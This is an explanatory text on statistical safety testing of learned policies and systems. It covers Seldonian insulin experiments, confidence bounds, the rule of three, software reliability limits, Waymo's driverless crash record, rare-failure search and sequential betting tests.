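Suppose a program tests two unsafe policies on the same held-out data and releases either one if it passes. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of releasing an unsafe policy can be as high as 10%. If the program tested 27 barely unsafe policies with independent results, this chance would be 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 75%. Results from the same data are usually related, which lowers this chance, but a program that tests thousands of policies can still easily find an unsafe one that passes by luck.

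The program can test several candidates if it makes each test stricter. In the 2019 insulin experiment, Thomas and colleagues fixed 27 candidates in advance and held out no data. They computed 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the old settings, and gave each an error probability of 0.05/28, or about 0.0018.

Testing several candidates on the same data at a stricter error probability widens the bound surprisingly little. Under a normal approximation, the bound from n episodes has width 1.645σ/√n for one candidate and 2.91σ/√n at the stricter error probability. Holding out half the data to test a single candidate gives a width of 1.645σ/√(n/2), or 2.33σ/√n, the same as testing five candidates on all the data. Even for a million candidates, the multiplier would be only 5.3, although the normal approximation is unreliable at such small error probabilities. The bigger problem is that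 settings such as CR and CF can take any value in a range, so there are infinitely many candidates. A program that searches the whole range needs held-out data or a more complicated proof.

The same problem arises when a developer gets "No Solution Found", adjusts the policy and tests it again on the same held-out episodes. The incremental algorithm that Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2015 has a mild form of this problem. It releases a policy, uses it to collect more episodes, and then looks for a better one. Held-out episodes from early rounds influence which policies the algorithm considers later, and the algorithm reuses them to test those policies. Discarding them would have left far fewer episodes for the later tests. Thomas and colleagues argue that the influence is small, and in their experiments the algorithm wrongly declared a policy safe less than 0.6% of the time, compared with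 the 5% they allowed.

### The insulin experiment

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, a tutorial for software from the University of Massachusetts, describes another insulin experiment. A physician proposes a CR between 5 and 15 and a CF between 15 and 25 for one simulated patient, and each day the pump draws both settings at random from these ranges. The program looks for a smaller range that gives better returns without causing more low blood sugar. Each range is a policy, and each day is an episode.

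The simulator has 30 virtual patients, but for many of them, blood sugar reached physically impossible values within hours at every reasonable setting, so the tutorial uses a less volatile patient, "adult#008".

The safety score depends on a blood sugar reading every three minutes. A reading at or above the target of 108 scores 0, and lower readings score less. The day's score is the average. If blood sugar falls below 36 or rises above 350, the simulation stops and the rest of the day gets the worst possible score. (In the code, this also applies to the safety score, so a day that ends with extremely high blood sugar counts as unsafe too.)

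The formula printed in the tutorial multiplies the distance below the target by 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The worst possible score would then be about −0.000001, which can't be right, since the threshold is −5.4. The code first raises the distance to the fifth power, so the worst score is

−1.5 × 10⁻⁸ × 72⁵ = −29.

Scores vary so much from day to day because of the fifth power. A blood sugar reading of 90 scores −0.03, one of 70 scores −1.2, and one of 54 scores −6.9. If blood sugar falls below 36 at noon, the day's score can't be better than −14.5. The day's score therefore depends mostly on whether, and how early, blood sugar drops very low.

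The threshold of −5.4 is the average safety score over 5,000 simulated days with the physician's ranges. The probability that the program releases a range with a lower expected score must be at most δ = 0.05. The program uses half of its data to choose a candidate range and the other half to test it.

In an early version, the program could choose candidate ranges of any shape and size. It shrank them until they contained only a few days, and penalising small ranges didn't fully solve the problem. In the final version, the range must be a square with a third of the original area, and the program chooses only its position.

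The experiment covered ten amounts of data, from about 3 to 2,500 days, with 100 trials for each. Each trial measured the quality of the chosen range on 2,000 new simulated days. The program first released new ranges with about 15 days of data, but it needed about 1,000 days to release one in every trial. These figures are rough because each amount of data was about twice the previous one. None of the released ranges broke the constraint. A comparison program that used the same search without the constraint or test chose ranges that broke the constraint with up to 100 days of data. The two programs had about the same expected returns, so the constraint didn't reduce the quality of the released policies.

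Zero violations in 100 trials is good evidence that the true violation rate for a given amount of data is below 3%. But the guarantee behind this result must be approximate, at least for small amounts of data. The tutorial uses the Seldonian Toolkit's default bound without naming it, and the following calculation shows that this bound can't be distribution-free.

A range that scores −29 on 19% of days and 0 on all others has an expected score of −5.5, so it is unsafe. It would still score 0 on 14 days in a row with probability 0.81¹⁴, or 5.2%, which is more than the allowed 5%. A distribution-free bound therefore can't exceed the threshold after 14 days, even if all of them score 0. The program holds out at most eight days when it has 15 days of data, and at most 13 when it has 25. Since it released ranges with about 15 days of data, its bound must rely on some further assumption, as Student's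 t bound does. A t bound is often too high when scores have a long tail of bad days, but that didn't lead to any unsafe releases in this experiment.

### Only one day in six counts

A third of the days fall within the candidate range by chance, and the program holds out half of those for the test. The test therefore uses only one day in six, or about 167 of 1,000 days of treatment.

The following figures are illustrative, not results from the experiment. They assume a t bound, normally distributed averages, and a standard deviation of 8 points between days. With scores between −29 and 0 and an average of −5.4, the standard deviation can't exceed 11.3. For 167 usable days, the standard error is 8/√167, or 0.62, and the width of the bound is about 1.02. The table shows how often a candidate passes, depending on its safety margin.

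| True safety margin | 100 days of treatment | 1,000 days | 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (unsafe) | 3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 20% | 82% |
| 1 | 12% | 48% | over 99% |
| 2 | 25% | 94% | over 99% |
| 3 | 42% | over 99% | over 99% |

With 100 days of data, the test barely distinguishes a slightly safe range from a slightly unsafe one. With 1,000 days, it rejects 80% of ranges that are 0.5 points safer than required and more than 99% of those that are 0.5 points less safe than required. A range that is 0.5 points safer than required would need about 9,500 days of data, or 26 years, to pass 80% of the time.

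A less strict test would accept more good ranges, but also more unsafe ones. At δ = 0.2 and 1,000 days, a range with a margin of 0.5 would pass about half the time instead of 20%. A range that is unsafe by 0.5 would pass 5% of the time instead of 0.7%, and a range just below the threshold would pass 20% of the time.

### Does the test reject the best policies?

One could argue as follows that safety tests are bound to reject the best policies:

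1. The lower confidence bound lies below the estimate.
2. The best policies often have small safety margins.
3. So their lower bounds usually fall below the threshold, and the test rejects them.

The bound lies below the estimate, but the distance between them shrinks as the user collects more data. A policy passes about half the time if its margin equals that distance, and more often if its margin is larger. With enough data, any policy with a positive margin will almost certainly pass. A policy exactly at the threshold passes only 5% of the time, however much data the user collects.

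Whether the best policies have small safety margins depends on how the return relates to the safety score. Suppose a hospital delivery robot makes more deliveries on time when it drives faster, but also bumps into more people. Its best speed is the highest one that the safety threshold allows, so the margin at that speed is zero. The hospital has to choose a slower speed with enough margin to pass the test. With four times as many rounds, the required margin would be half as large.

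In the Seldonian Toolkit's experiment, the return and the safety score mostly rise and fall together. The return includes the same penalty for low blood sugar and adds one for high blood sugar. The physician's ranges had an expected return of −6.1 and an expected safety score of −5.4, so high blood sugar accounted for only 0.7 points. The program therefore can't improve the return by more than 0.7 without also improving the safety score, so a range with a much better return has a large safety margin. This may be why the program eventually released a range in every trial. If the standard deviation is around 8, passing all 100 tests with 1,000 days of data suggests margins of at least 2 points.

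So the argument works when returns and safety conflict, or when the margins are small compared with the width of the bound. Otherwise, the best policies can pass easily.

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, October 2026) studies a program that learns while it acts and has to find out which actions keep the average cost at each step below a threshold. The paper shows theoretically that slightly unsafe actions take many tries to rule out: if an action exceeds the threshold by c, the number of tries needed is roughly proportional to 1/c². The number of episodes needed to compare two policies depends on the gap between them in the same way.

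An action can also be unsafe because of where it leads. Suppose that an action is harmless in itself but has a 1% chance of leading to a situation with no safe way out. The program reaches that situation on average once in a hundred tries, so it needs about a hundred times as many tries as it takes to recognise the situation itself as unsafe. Zuo and colleagues construct problems in which no reliable method can improve on these figures by more than a constant factor.

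The variance of the returns doesn't appear in this measure of difficulty. Even if every safe policy earned the same return in every episode, the program would still have to use noisy observations of the policies' costs to learn which ones are safe. In a safety test, then, a more precise estimate of the return doesn't help if the safety score is a separate number that remains noisy.

However, the program that Zuo and colleagues study keeps an action as an option until there is evidence that it is unsafe, so the program takes some unsafe actions while learning. A safety test instead keeps the old policy until there is evidence that the new one is safe. When the differences are small, the program takes more unsafe actions and the safety test rejects more improvements.

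### How many data successful tests have needed

Thomas and colleagues (2015) showed that a test can be practical even with a distribution-free bound. In the mountain-car task, they gave the program 50, 200, 900 or 5,000 episodes and ran 100 trials at each size. The threshold was an estimate of the original policy's expected return. With the distribution-free bound, the program never changed the policy at 50 episodes, found safe improvements at 900, and found an optimal policy at 5,000. The t bound and the bootstrap both needed fewer episodes.

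With few episodes, the program tended to propose candidates that did very well on the training set and then failed the test. Thomas and colleagues reduced this problem by limiting how far a candidate could move from the old policy. The candidate takes each action with probability

α × (new policy's probability) + (1 − α) × (old policy's probability),

and the program chooses α by cross-validation, which means that it repeatedly searches for a policy on one part of the training set and evaluates it on the rest. If the old policy takes an action 40% of the time and α is 0.5, the candidate takes it between 20% and 70% of the time. This reduced the number of episodes needed with the distribution-free bound from 900 to 400. Limiting the changes also keeps the importance weights small, so the old episodes are more informative about the candidate.

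In the incremental version, where each new policy collects the next episodes, the bootstrap led to improvements after as few as 50 episodes, the smallest batch in these experiments. The incremental version also reached better policies than the ordinary version with the same number of episodes, because better policies produce more relevant data. After 200 mountain-car episodes with the t bound or the bootstrap, the incremental version's average return was between 0.7 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 for the ordinary version.

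All of these tests used the return as the safety score, so the best policy also had the largest safety margin. They don't show how many episodes the program would need if safety and returns conflicted. A simulated car can run 900 episodes quickly, but they would take a person with an insulin pump two and a half years.

The 2019 insulin experiment by Thomas and colleagues needed less time. It used a simulated patient called "adult#003" in a more detailed simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical testing. Across 200 trials, the program began releasing new settings with about one month of data and always released them with about 180 days. It never released settings that made low blood sugar worse. The comparison algorithm, which had no safety test, needed about 75 days of data before at least 95% of its choices were safe. The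 safety test began to pass candidates frequently at about the same point, so the guarantee caused little delay.

If the scores had varied equally in both experiments, the toolkit's design would have needed only about half as many days as the 2019 design. In the 2019 design, a quarter of all days fell within each candidate range and the test used all of them, but the stricter error probability made each bound 1.77 times as wide, which takes 3.1 times as many days to offset. One likely reason for the faster results in 2019 is that the safety score squares the distance below the target instead of raising it to the fifth power, so extreme readings affect it less.

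Thomas and colleagues also reduced the variance by using a model of a similar patient. The best settings for that model would have caused frequent hypoglycaemia in the experiment's target patient, so the program couldn't have relied on the model alone. Without the model, the results were slightly weaker and the program released unsafe settings more often, but still well under 5% of the time.

The program also needed more data when the safety score recorded only the share of the day spent in hypoglycaemia, probably because fewer readings affected the score. With the original score, the program often released settings that increased the time with high blood sugar, because the constraint did not prevent this. Thomas and colleagues could also forbid such an increase, but this constraint conflicts with the return, because changes that reduced low blood sugar in this patient raised high blood sugar.

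Both insulin experiments used simulated patients, with the same random process generating each day. Thomas and colleagues present their experiment as a proof of principle and warn against using the resulting policies in treatment.

### False records

The safety test assumes that the data are correct. Ozisik and Thomas, in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), found that one false record can break the guarantees of several Seldonian algorithms. They mention treatment data from intensive care, where doctors' handwritten notes can contain errors or name the wrong drug.

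A false record does the most damage when it has a high return and a large importance weight. Suppose the hospital has records of 100,000 rounds from its old delivery robot, and weighted importance sampling gives the new policy an estimate of 0.70. The weights of these rounds add up to about 100,000. A single false record of a perfect round with 20 lift trips has a weight of about 127,000, which raises the estimate to 0.87. If the test treats this estimate as an average of 100,000 ordinary returns, Hoeffding's bound subtracts only 0.004, and a policy that doesn't meet a threshold of 0.80 passes easily.

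The hospital can't simply delete such records, because a rare but real round would look the same. Ozisik and Thomas propose an algorithm that limits the size of the weights, but the user has to know the maximum number of false records. In the toolkit's insulin experiment, every usable day has the same weight. With 167 such days averaging −5.9, a false record of a perfect day would raise the average by only about 0.04.

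### Tests of fine-tuned language models

Safety tests are easier to run on language models, because a developer can try a new model on held-out prompts without importance weights. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further) to make it more helpful, and wants 95% confidence that at most 1% of its answers to held-out prompts are harmful. If the true rate is 0.8%, the model passes an exact test about 10% of the time with 1,000 prompts and about 65% of the time with 10,000.

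If another model decides which answers are harmful, the guarantee covers only that model's ratings, and the model may miss some kinds of harm completely. The test prompts also have to resemble those users will write. Fine-tuning usually produces many intermediate versions of a model, so the developer has to choose one before the test or divide δ among all the versions they test.

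## Rare catastrophic outcomes

A 1% rate of serious accidents is usually far too high. A hospital robot that makes five rounds a day and knocks a patient down in 1% of them does so every 20 days on average. Showing that accidents are much rarer than this takes many episodes, because a safe policy and a fairly dangerous one both complete almost all their rounds without an accident.

Rare disasters are the extreme case of widely varying returns. If a disaster has probability p and subtracts L from the return, independently of everything else in the episode, it lowers the expected return by pL and adds p(1−p)L² to the variance. A 10-point loss in one episode out of ten and a 1,000-point loss in one out of a thousand both lower the expected return by 1 point, but the first adds 9 to the variance and the second adds 999. Yet 90% of samples of 100 episodes include no 1,000-point loss, which is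 why Student's t bound failed so badly on returns of this kind.

### The rule of three

Suppose the robot completes n independent rounds without an accident. If the true accident probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1−p)ⁿ. The hospital can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The limit is where

(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1−p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so

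p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean rounds, the hospital knows only that the accident rate is below 1%. To show a rate below 0.1%, it needs 3,000 clean rounds, which take 600 days. The rule assumes that rounds are independent and that the accident probability stays the same, but it doesn't rely on a normal approximation.

One accident in n rounds raises the upper limit on the accident rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n, so a good policy can fail the test by bad luck. For example, a robot with a true accident rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of at least one accident in 300 rounds.

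Comparing two policies takes more episodes still. For accident rates of 1% and 2%, the general sample-size formula, with a 5% one-sided error rate and 80% power, gives

6.18 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01²,

or about 1,800 rounds per policy. If both rates are ten times lower, the comparison takes ten times as many rounds. In either case, the hospital should expect about 55 accidents in total before it can reliably tell that one policy is twice as dangerous as the other.

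### Software that may fail once in a billion missions

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone tested learned policies. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes the classic argument. It considers software that lives depend on, where the required probability of failure is between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours.

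By the rule of three, showing that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁹ per mission takes three billion missions without a failure. If each mission lasts an hour, that is about 342,000 years on one computer. Ten thousand computers running in parallel would need 34 years, and after a failure the engineers would have to fix the fault and start again. For a target of 10⁻⁷, the same computers would need only about four months, so the feasibility of testing depends heavily on the target and on how many copies can run at once.

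Butler and Finelli also examined two ways of avoiding so much testing. One is to use reliability growth models, which predict how reliable the software will be after further fixes from the falling rate at which testers find faults. They conclude that these models also need excessive amounts of testing.

The other idea is to have two teams write the program separately, so that one version can take over if the other fails. If each version fails once in 100,000 missions and the failures are independent, both fail together only once in ten billion missions. Testing each version would take just 300,000 missions. But if one failure in a thousand comes from a mistake that both teams made, both versions fail together once in 100 million missions, which is ten times the limit of 10⁻⁹ per mission. Experiments can't justify assuming independence at this level, because testers would have to count joint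 failures, which are as rare as the failures they were trying to avoid counting.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observe that requirements for critical software often lie near or beyond the state of the art. Engineers may be unable to build software that meets these requirements, but more often they can't show that they have. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, write that a requirement of less than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for some safety-critical systems prompted the original paper.

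A Bayesian calculation gives a similarly pessimistic result. Suppose every failure rate seemed equally plausible before the test, and the software has since run for t hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another x hours without failing is then t/(t+x). After one year without failure, the chance of a second such year is only one half. Anyone who claims a higher probability needs other evidence, such as a mathematical proof about the program or the record of very similar programs. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels of reliability that one can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

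### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. They used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three then gives

3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles

without a death, to show with 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. One death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million.

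Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes far more miles. With 80% power, detecting a death rate 20% below the human rate takes more than 10 billion miles, and detecting one 5% below it takes more than 200 billion. Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't demonstrate safety before the cars go on sale.

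*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Derek Jones, 2025) quotes a message in which Strigini describes two important premises of their argument. The first is that the car and the way people use it stay the same. The second is that the only evidence of safety is how far the car has driven without an accident. Strigini considers the conclusion correct under these premises. A developer can reject the second premise by relying on simulations or engineering analysis, but then has to show that this evidence is reliable.

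Waiting for proof of safety may also lead to more deaths. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that cars released early might catch up with the average human driver sooner and save more lives overall. It adds that public anger after a crash could stop the industry.

### What driverless fleets have shown by 2026

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The company estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58.

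The table gives Waymo's figures by type of crash, with the expected count for human drivers first and Waymo's count second.

| Type of crash | Any reported injury | An airbag deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 / 15 | 241 / 12 |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 / 88 | 57 / 34 |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 / 12 | 23 / 3 |
| Single vehicle | 72 / 2 | 54 / 0 |
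| Secondary crash | 55 / 23 | 30 / 19 |
| Head-on | – | 13 / 9 |
| Pedestrian | 93 / 7 | – |
| Cyclist | 65 / 9 | – |
| Motorcycle | 43 / 8 | – |

All of these differences are statistically significant except those for airbag deployments in head-on and secondary crashes. Nine head-on crashes instead of 13 could easily be due to chance.

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles to detect a significant difference. At the national death rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of showing a difference with 95% confidence. With one death, Waymo would need about nine more months to reach that level at its current pace of about 4 million miles a week. The national rate is also a poor comparison because Waymo's analysis excludes freeways and covers only a few cities.

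A record of zero crashes is stronger evidence of safety when more crashes were expected. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had no serious crash in their first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where typical drivers would have had about 1.2. Average drivers would match that record 30% of the time. The cars also had no serious crash in Los Angeles, where average drivers would have had about 10 by June. Average drivers would match that record about once in 20,000 attempts. A chart that gives a 100% reduction for both cities does not show this difference in the strength of the evidence.

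An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) covers a shorter distance, about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the cars crashed 4% more often than human drivers.

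The 68% figure depends on judgement, because companies have to report many scrapes that a human driver would never mention to the police. The IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes individually and kept the 22% that they decided a reasonable person would have reported. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, since other companies don't publish their mileage. The institute's president concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but that the current reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

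Critics also question the comparison with average drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that new cars full of expensive sensors should do better than a fleet with many old cars and distracted drivers, mostly because of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites an insurance study that partly answers this. Over 25 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021 and 92% fewer than all human-driven cars, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference. But Waymo collaborated on that study, and the comparison still includes drunk and distracted drivers.

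The assumption that the car stays the same is harder to meet. Waymo combines miles from many versions of its software and hardware because each version alone would have too little data. The combined record is good evidence of what the fleet has done so far. A new version has no miles of its own, so the record applies to it only if the update didn't introduce new faults. Waymo uses separate checks to decide whether each release is ready.

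The fleet data confirm that driving can demonstrate safety for common kinds of crash once thousands of cars are on the road. This is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's claim, which was about demonstrating safety before release, because nearly all of these miles were driven after release.

### Searching for failures

Testers who can choose the starting conditions can search for failures instead of waiting for them to happen. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* on a simulated racing car, where any collision with a wall counted as a failure, and on a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. After 300,000 training episodes, the humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so even 100,000 random test episodes could easily miss the failure.

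Their method makes use of the failures of earlier, worse versions of the policy:

1. During training, the program records the starting conditions of each episode, how far training had progressed, and whether the policy failed.
2. A neural network learns from these records to predict the probability of failure.
3. The tester draws many possible starting conditions, which costs almost nothing, and runs an episode only from the one with the highest predicted probability.
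4. If the policy doesn't fail, the tester draws a new set and tries again.

For the body, this search found a fall after 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For the car, it took 5 episodes instead of 1,000. These are medians over five trained policies. A simpler search, which replayed every starting position that had caused a fall in training, took about 10,000 episodes for the body.

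Finding a failure doesn't show how often failures happen in ordinary use. To estimate that rate, Uesato and colleagues run more episodes from risky starting conditions and correct for the oversampling with importance weights. These weights are easy to calculate because the tester chooses the sampling probabilities. The estimate has the lowest variance when the tester samples each starting condition in proportion to its normal frequency times the square root of its failure probability.

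For example, suppose 1% of starting positions are difficult and lead to a fall in 1 of every 1,000 episodes, while the rest lead to a fall in 1 of every 10 million. The difficult positions are 10,000 times as risky, so the tester makes each of them 100 times as likely to appear relative to the others, using the square root of the risk ratio. About half of the test episodes then start from a difficult position. The tester sees a fall about once in 2,000 episodes instead of once in 100,000, and counts each fall from a difficult position as 0.02 of a fall.

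The method works well only if the final policy fails in ways that resemble the failures of earlier versions. If training removed all the old faults but introduced a new one, the network would predict a low risk where the policy now fails. The estimated failure rate would still be unbiased as long as every starting condition had some chance of being tested, but most estimates would be too low and an occasional one would be far too high. The tester also has to know how often each starting condition occurs in normal use. This is easy in a simulator, but it is hard to determine for a policy used in a hospital.

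Using a related method, Waymo researchers reconstructed human drivers' fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what would have happened with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. We can learn from these simulations about deaths that human drivers cause, but not about crashes that only a computer would cause.

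### Extrapolating from the most extreme cases

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text, so a developer can calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is even if it never appears in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such probabilities to predict what a model will do when it receives many more prompts than the developer could test.

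The developer converts each prompt's probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and looks at the prompts with the highest scores. Extreme value theory, the part of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, suggests that plotting the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score against that score gives a roughly straight line at the highest scores. The developer fits this line to the test data and extends it to higher scores.

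In a hypothetical test with 1,000 prompts, the highest probability of a harmful answer is 10⁻⁴ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶. So one prompt in 100 reaches 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. If the straight-line trend continues, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent by a third of its current value. The worst of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of about 0.2%, the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst of a million about 6.5%. A developer who had only read one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

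Jones, Tong and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as in the test. The forecasts also assume that prompts after release come from the same distribution as those in the test, which fails if users deliberately search for prompts that get harmful answers. They further assume that the straight line continues beyond the data. Small changes in the data can also change the forecast substantially. If the tenth-highest probability in the example had been 10⁻⁵, the forecast for the worst of a million prompts would fall from 6.5% to 0.9%.

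### Counting near-misses

The hospital could also count near-misses, such as rounds in which the robot brakes within a few centimetres of a patient. If the old policy had 50 near-misses for every collision, and the new one has 20 near-misses in 1,000 rounds, the hospital might estimate that the new policy causes one collision in 2,500 rounds. This estimate is much more precise than one from collisions alone, because it uses 20 events, while the 1,000 rounds probably include no collisions.

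The estimate is right only if the new policy also has 50 near-misses for every collision. A policy that drives closer to people but brakes more reliably would have more near-misses and fewer collisions. A policy whose camera fails to detect people in wheelchairs would hit them without braking and might have hardly any near-misses.

The ratio of serious crashes to all injury crashes changed between human drivers and Waymo's driverless cars. From Waymo's figures, about one in 18 injury crashes in the human benchmark was serious, compared with one in 61 for its cars. Applying the human ratio to the cars' 183 injury crashes would have predicted about 10 serious ones, but there were 3. Some of this difference may come from reporting, because Waymo counts every alleged injury, and the only figure it adjusts upwards for unreported crashes is the human figure for all injuries.

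The prediction was too pessimistic in this case, but we can't assume the same for deaths, particularly since the reduction varies so much between types of crash. If fatal crashes include an unusually large share of head-on collisions, where Waymo hasn't yet shown a clear difference, the overall reduction in injuries may overstate the reduction in deaths.

### A good average with an unacceptable risk

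A guarantee on the expected return, as in most of the earlier experiments, doesn't directly limit the probability of a disaster.

Suppose the hospital's old policy always has a return of 0.71 and never causes an accident. The new one has a return of 0.75 in normal rounds, but knocks a patient down in one round out of 1,000, for which the hospital subtracts 10 points. Its expected return is

0.75 − 0.001 × 10 = 0.74.

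The new policy's expected return exceeds both the old policy's and a threshold of 0.70. With enough data, the new policy will pass a correct safety test and be released, and the robot will then knock a patient down every 200 days on average. If the hospital had also required at most one accident in 10,000 rounds, the new policy would have ten times the allowed accident rate.

A guarantee on the worst tail, such as the average return over the worst 1% of rounds, also depends on the tail size the user chooses. For the new policy, a tenth of the worst 1% of rounds are accidents with a return of −9.25, so the average over that tail is −0.25, but the average over the worst 5% is 0.55. A hospital that required an average of at least 0.5 over the worst 5% of rounds would accept the policy. A smaller tail gives accidents more weight in the average but leaves fewer rounds from which to estimate it.

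The hospital could raise the penalty until the guarantee on the expected return also limits the accident rate. Since returns never exceed 1, a policy with an expected return of at least 0.70 can have an accident rate of at most 0.3/L, where L is the penalty. A penalty of 10 points allows a rate of up to 3%. Limiting the rate to one in 10,000 requires a penalty of 3,000 points.

Such a large penalty makes the test very slow. After n clean rounds, the hospital still can't rule out an accident rate of 3/n, which would lower the expected return by 3L/n. A distribution-free lower bound therefore can't be much higher than 0.75 − 3L/n. With a penalty of 3,000, the hospital needs at least 180,000 clean rounds for the bound to reach 0.70. Testing the accident rate directly takes 30,000 clean rounds, which is still more than 16 years at five rounds a day.

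## Testing two policies episode by episode

The number of rounds a hospital needs to compare two delivery policies depends on the difference in their performance, which it doesn't know beforehand. If it runs 50 rounds with each policy and the result falls just short of significance, it may want to run 50 more and test again. With an ordinary test, this produces more false positives, though researchers often see it as a legitimate way to increase power, according to *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N*. A sequential test keeps the false positive rate below the chosen limit even if the hospital checks the results after every round.

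### Why testing again raises the error rate

Suppose the two policies are equally good. The first test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference, and if it finds none, the second test could still wrongly find one. The second test reuses the first 50 rounds, so the two results are correlated and the total error rate is about 8%, instead of the nearly 10% it would be if the tests were independent. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the error rate for more than two equally spaced two-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

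| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

If a hospital keeps adding rounds and testing without limit, its chance of eventually getting a false positive is 100%. Each time the data grow tenfold, nine tenths of them are new, so the next test has an almost independent 5% chance of a false positive.

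Two hospitals can have identical data from 100 rounds per policy and still have different error rates. This can happen if one planned 100 rounds from the start, while the other would have stopped at 50 and declared a winner if the early results had been clear enough. Their error rates can differ because an error rate also depends on what a hospital would have done with other data.

*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* notes that repeated testing raises power as well as the error rate. A large fixed sample can also require more observations than necessary, and Albers (2019) points out in *The problem with unadjusted multiple and sequential statistical testing* that medical researchers have an ethical obligation to avoid this. In the hospital's comparison, half of all rounds use the worse policy, so a longer test means more rounds under that policy.

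The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the planned tests, so that each of ten tests uses 0.5%. This is valid but stricter than necessary, because the results of successive tests are closely related. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder and colleagues applied this correction to a standard test for success rates, checking after every trial for up to 100 trials. The corrected test had much less power than tests designed for sequential use.

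### The betting test

*Beyond Binary Success* by Snyder and colleagues presents a sequential test called N-SCORE, which applies the idea behind betting bounds to the difference between two policies. It requires returns between 0 and 1 and works as follows:

1. The evidence starts at 1.
2. The tester chooses a bet ξ between 0 and 1, using only earlier results.
3. The tester runs one episode with each policy. The old policy's return is r₀ and the new one's is r₁.
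4. The tester multiplies the evidence by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀).
5. If the evidence has reached 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05, the tester stops and declares the new policy better. Otherwise, the tester returns to step 2, or stops without a verdict if there is no budget left.

With ξ = 0.17, a round where the new policy scores 0.9 and the old one 0.6 raises the evidence by 5.1%. If the next round has the opposite scores, the evidence falls by 5.1%, to 0.997, which is slightly below its starting value of 1 even though the two policies now have the same average return. This loss grows with the square of ξ, so large bets lose a lot of evidence when returns vary widely.

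If the new policy is no better than the old one, the average difference r₁ − r₀ is zero or negative. The factor in step 4 then averages at most 1, so the expected evidence never exceeds 1, however many pairs the tester runs. The probability that the evidence ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, by Ville's inequality (1939).

The reason is the same as for betting bounds on a single policy, and it applies whenever the hospital checks the evidence. If the hospital stopped updating its evidence when it first reached 20, the expected value would still be at most 1, so the evidence can reach 20 at most 5% of the time.

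The hospital can therefore check the evidence after every pair, stop at any time, and resume a month later. It can't reset the evidence to 1 after a bad start, because that would begin a second test with its own 5% chance of error.

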